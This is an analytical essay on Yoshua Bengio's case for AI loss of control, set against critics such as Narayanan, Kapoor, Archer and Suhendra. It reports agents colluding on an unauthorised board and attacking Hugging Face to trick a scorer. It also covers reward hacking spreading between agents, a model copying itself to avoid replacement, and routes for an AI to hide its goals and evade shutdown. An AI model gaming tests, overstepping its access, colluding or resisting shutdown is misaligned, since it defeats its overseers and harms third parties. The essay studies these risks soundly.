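In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) question the comparison between a human mind and a machine. They argue that biology has never set the limit on what people can do. Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. AI is another of these tools. On this view, the important question is how much power people and AI systems have to change the world, and a machine that outperforms an unaided person may still be less powerful than people who use machines.

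In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

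They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer could check every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is weak evidence about how well 10,000 agents would run a hospital, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

Bengio could accept much of this and still defend Hypothesis 2, which is about intelligence, not power. He could also reply that AI systems can use tools and form organisations. In the May post, he imagined systems that resemble corporations but are smarter than the largest ones and can act without human staff. Such a system would still need bank accounts, contracts and computers, which people and their institutions currently control.

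LeCun expects people to stay in charge of this kind of work. He told Manyika that AI would act as a staff of research assistants, perhaps better than the scientists at solving individual problems, while people decided what to work on. This arrangement makes people more capable only as long as they add something to the result. Researchers could test whether they do by giving the same open-ended projects to AI systems alone and to people working with them. If the mixed teams keep doing better, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that tools raise human ability along with machine ability. If the people make no difference or slow the work down, access to AI will no longer keep human ability level with machine ability.

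## How superior ability is meant to lead to loss of control

Hypothesis 2 describes what a machine could do, but a very capable machine may still be harmless. In the May 2023 post, Bengio used three claims to connect superior ability to danger.

### From Hypothesis 2 to a rogue AI

Claim 1 is that, if Hypotheses 1 and 2 are true, someone could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed. Such a system sets its own goals, possibly as steps towards goals people gave it, and acts to achieve them. The hypotheses imply that superintelligence is possible, and engineers can already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

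According to Bengio's Claim 2, this system would be *potentially rogue* unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humans. He imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without specifying what they meant by harm. The AI might then design a virus to kill much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle to the goal.

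Claim 3 is that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence. Bengio thought that more than two decades of safety research had shown how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals was therefore clearly possible.

Claim 2 follows almost directly from the definitions, as Bengio acknowledged, and it applies even to a superintelligent AI that never hurts anyone, if nobody can guarantee its good behaviour. All three claims concern what could happen, so a reader could accept them and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Bengio therefore described how one might happen. Someone might build a rogue AI to kill people, or an army or company might build one by accident while developing autonomous systems to gain an edge over competitors.

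In the accidental case, superior ability makes an existing error worse. Bengio compared AI systems to corporations. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods without doing harm, but can only give them measurable instructions, such as maximising profit within the law. A more powerful corporation finds more loopholes and can lobby to change the law. Similarly, a small error in an AI's goals matters more when the system outperforms everyone who might correct it. In the FAQ, Bengio added that most people have comparable intellects and many weak people can unite against a strong one. A superintelligent machine might be too strong for this to work.

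### What else the danger requires

In his testimony, Bengio listed four factors that governments could influence:

- *access*, meaning who can use powerful AI and under what rules
- *misalignment*, a gap between what people intend an AI to do and what it pursues
- *raw intellectual power*, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data
- *scope of actions*, meaning how much harm the AI could do, directly or through people, despite society's defences

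The digital advantages mainly increase intellectual power, but the damage a system can do also depends on what it controls. A brilliant system that controls only a building's heating can do less damage than a mediocre one that controls weapons.

Bengio also told the senators that an AI's goals are separate from its ability to achieve them. An operator can replace a harmless goal with a malicious one by changing the instructions. Even a well-meaning operator cannot anticipate every circumstance in the instructions, just as someone writing a contract cannot. A contractor may fully understand what a contract intends and still exploit its wording, so a better understanding of people would not necessarily make an AI serve them better.

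Bengio's proposal for safer AI suggests that he does not consider ability alone dangerous. In the 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would be highly capable but have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. People could use it for research, or to estimate the harm another AI system's action might cause and block the action if the risk was too high. The researchers expected it to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would come closer to the correct probabilities.

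But some people could use a Scientist AI to do harm. Someone could repeatedly ask it what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer and report the result. The program and its user would then act together as an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also wanted laws and security measures.

### The formula for catastrophic risk

The FAQ includes a poll that asks experts to estimate four probabilities. Bengio combined them in a formula for the approximate risk of catastrophe if society did not change its laws or institutions:

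risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The values in the table are only for illustration.

| Term | Probability that… | Value | Likely effect of the digital advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | within 10 years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford | 0.5 | Increase |
| PB | given A, someone deliberately instructs such an AI to do something catastrophic | 0.2 | Little direct effect |
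| PC | given A, someone's instructions make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 0.3 | Little direct effect |
| PD | given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe | 0.8 | Decrease |

The middle part of the formula is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which here is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Multiplying this by 0.5, the chance that the technology exists, and by 0.2, the chance that defences fail, gives a risk of 0.044, or 4.4%.

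If the advantages raised PA to 0.7, the risk would be 6.2%. A system that can copy itself is harder to stop, so the advantages might instead lower PD to 0.6, which would make the risk 8.8%. Both changes together would make it 12.3%. But if PB and PC were zero, the risk would be zero however capable the machines became.

Bengio recommended averaging the result over a range of values, since nobody knows the true ones. Averaging matters because the advantages raise PA and lower PD together. If the advantages are equally likely to be strong, with PA at 0.8 and PD at 0.6, or weak, with PA at 0.2 and PD at 1, then PA still averages 0.5 and PD 0.8. But the average risk is 7.0%, compared with the 4.4% calculated from those two averages.

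He also wrote that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. If everyone with access posed an equal and independent risk, the total risk would fall by a factor of about 760, to less than 0.01%. The restriction would have to cover the weights, because anyone who obtained them could make more copies.

### Why an AI might avoid being switched off

Evolution gave animals a strong survival instinct, but engineers don't have to build one into a machine. An imagined critic in the FAQ asks why superhuman AI would have instincts for survival and domination when people could program it to be a tool.

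Bengio agreed that tools without goals would be safer, but he said that building them reliably was an open research problem. He also feared that someone would give an AI a survival goal on purpose. Even if nobody did, staying in operation would be an *instrumental goal*, one that helps with almost any other goal, because a system cannot finish its task once it is switched off. Gaining power and knowledge are instrumental goals too.

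Bengio suggested in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that learning to imitate human writing might reinforce this tendency in models, because self-preservation is a common theme in that writing. He explained that by "seeks" he means only that a system behaves as if it were pursuing what its training rewarded.

The reasoning about instrumental goals is stronger for systems that plan further ahead. A program that plans only a few minutes ahead gains little from still running next year. Bengio and colleagues listed short planning horizons among the ways to reduce danger, but a company that wants an AI to manage a project for months has to give up some of that protection.

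### Copying and the off switch

A system that tries to avoid shutdown is a serious problem only if it can succeed. When the FAQ's critic proposes unplugging a dangerous AI, Bengio answers that software is very easy to copy, so switching off one machine may not be enough. He adds that an AI might gain power too quickly or too quietly for people to react, and that people who depend on its services might resist turning it off.

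Bengio made the same point to the senators by asking whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to break into other computers and copy itself, so that nobody could easily shut it down. He also asked whether it would be impossible for the AI to earn money online or pay people to do things. He argued that safety required strong guarantees that these things were impossible, and that such guarantees were hard to give. This argument puts the burden of proof on the developers, but it does not show that an AI would succeed.

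In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI with a strong self-preservation goal would have to avoid being turned off, and that the surest way would be to stop depending on people and then make sure they could not interfere. Its copies might control robots to manage the physical world. If it still needed human labour, it could influence leaders, pay companies or break into infrastructure. While it was weaker than humans, it would be rational to hide its goals and appear cooperative.

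Bengio and colleagues doubted that people could rely on a deal with an AI more capable than humans, because a deal tends to last only while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. For example, two countries with nuclear weapons may keep the peace because an attack could destroy both. Bengio and colleagues also compared AI to an invasive species, which can displace a native species by being better at the same activities.

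An AI's durability makes it even harder to shut down. Police can stop a gang by arresting all its members, but stopping an AI means finding every stored copy of its weights as well as switching off every running copy. Even a trillion weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. But running a model that large takes several data-centre processors, so a hidden copy would have to steal computing power, rent it or persuade someone to provide it.

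In *How to Make AI Safe*, Bengio (2025) mentioned a controlled test in which a model due for replacement copied itself.

### Whether safe AI could protect people

The three claims don't establish that a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe. By the time someone builds one, other people may have powerful AI systems of their own, and the rogue AI would have to defeat those systems as well as the humans. The digital advantages don't favour either side, because the defenders' systems can also run as many copies and share what they learn.

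The FAQ formula only partly fills this gap. PD is the chance that *existing* defences will work, so it leaves out any that people might build with future AI. Bengio discussed those in his answers, where he agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one. But he worried that one system might suddenly become far more intelligent than all the others if someone found a better algorithm and ran it with the huge computing resources already available. Its handlers would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". Even a short lead would be dangerous, because the leader could run many copies of the system before anyone else caught up.

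The defenders' systems would also have to be safe, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Careful developers may wait for better safety methods while reckless ones go ahead. Attack may be easier than defence, in which case a majority of safe systems would not be enough. A defender against an engineered disease, for example, has to protect billions of people, while the attacker needs only one successful release.

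Bengio nevertheless proposed that neutral international organisations develop a safe superhuman AI to help protect people from rogue ones, while governments limit access to dangerous systems. His disagreement with the optimists is therefore mostly about timing. Defenders have a good chance if AI improves gradually and several groups stay close in capability, but a sudden lead for one system would justify much more of his concern.

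### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the evaluator METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

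Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. Greenblatt (2026) reported in a shorter account of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

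The incident involved some of the advantages Bengio had described. Almost all the activity came from instances of one internal model, with about 5% from a second. The instances shared discoveries in text rather than by merging their weights. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But the agents also had conflicts, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period under study. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

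It isn't clear why the agents cooperated. Bengio's explanation is that agents with overlapping goals have a reason to communicate and help one another. The forum post *Liquid Intelligence* disputes another possible explanation, that copies of a model are especially likely to cooperate. It calls the evidence for this weak and argues that AI models do not cooperate more with copies of themselves than with other models.

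The agents pursued a goal in ways that OpenAI had not intended, and they could reach computers outside the test. Causing harm this way did not require superhuman ability in general. However, the incident was not a lasting loss of control. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators did not know, and Hugging Face cut off access the next day. The agents' apparent aim was a passing score, so the attack is better evidence for harmful subgoals than for a drive to survive.

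The investigation also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, OpenAI set the dates they could cover, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the records. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. According to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise its own systems after the period under study.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gave a personal view that was more alarming than the joint report. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating incidents of six months earlier to an AI takeover. After another such jump, agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and Cotra expected the best agents to be capable of this within six months. They would have to hide from people, which the agents in July had mostly not tried to do.

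### How cheating spreads between agents

Communication can spread bad behaviour as well as knowledge. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

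Catching cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks without them.

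These results suggest that fast communication between agents, one of the digital advantages, may make misalignment more common as well as more powerful. The FAQ formula counts misalignment that comes from someone's instructions, but all of Vaid's agents had instructions not to cheat.

The effect did not occur in every model, and it did not always last. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the network agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

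### Whether the agents were going rogue

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. He told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and that AI needed guardrails similar to those on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) mentions that he later wrote an open letter asking workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving.

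In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), the philosopher Ken Archer and the computer science student Nobel Suhendra disagreed with this reading of the incidents. They argued that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself because it imagines a machine generally intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to see when it is following a command to an absurd conclusion. In their view, a truly general intelligence would stop and ask what the command meant. They described language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and cannot question whether it makes sense. They therefore saw the Hugging Face attack as showing the limits of AI's generality.

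This challenges the separation of goals from ability, which Bengio's argument depends on. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Archer and Suhendra could reply that producing a sentence about ethics is different from taking responsibility for an action. However, Claude Opus 5.5 questioned a faulty task in Vaid's experiments, so at least some language models can do what Archer and Suhendra consider a mark of general intelligence.

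Archer and Suhendra's essay is more persuasive as a criticism of the word "rogue", which suggests a machine with a will of its own. Bengio's definition does not require a will, so an autonomous system that could cause a catastrophe by failing to question its instructions is still potentially rogue in his sense. Archer and Suhendra agree that current AI poses risks.

Bengio expects this kind of misbehaviour to become more severe as AI improves, unless developers change how they train it. But if Archer and Suhendra are right, a machine with truly general intelligence would be more likely to question a bad plan. Researchers could test this by giving increasingly capable models, trained in similar ways, the same impossible tasks and counting how often each reports the problem instead of cheating.
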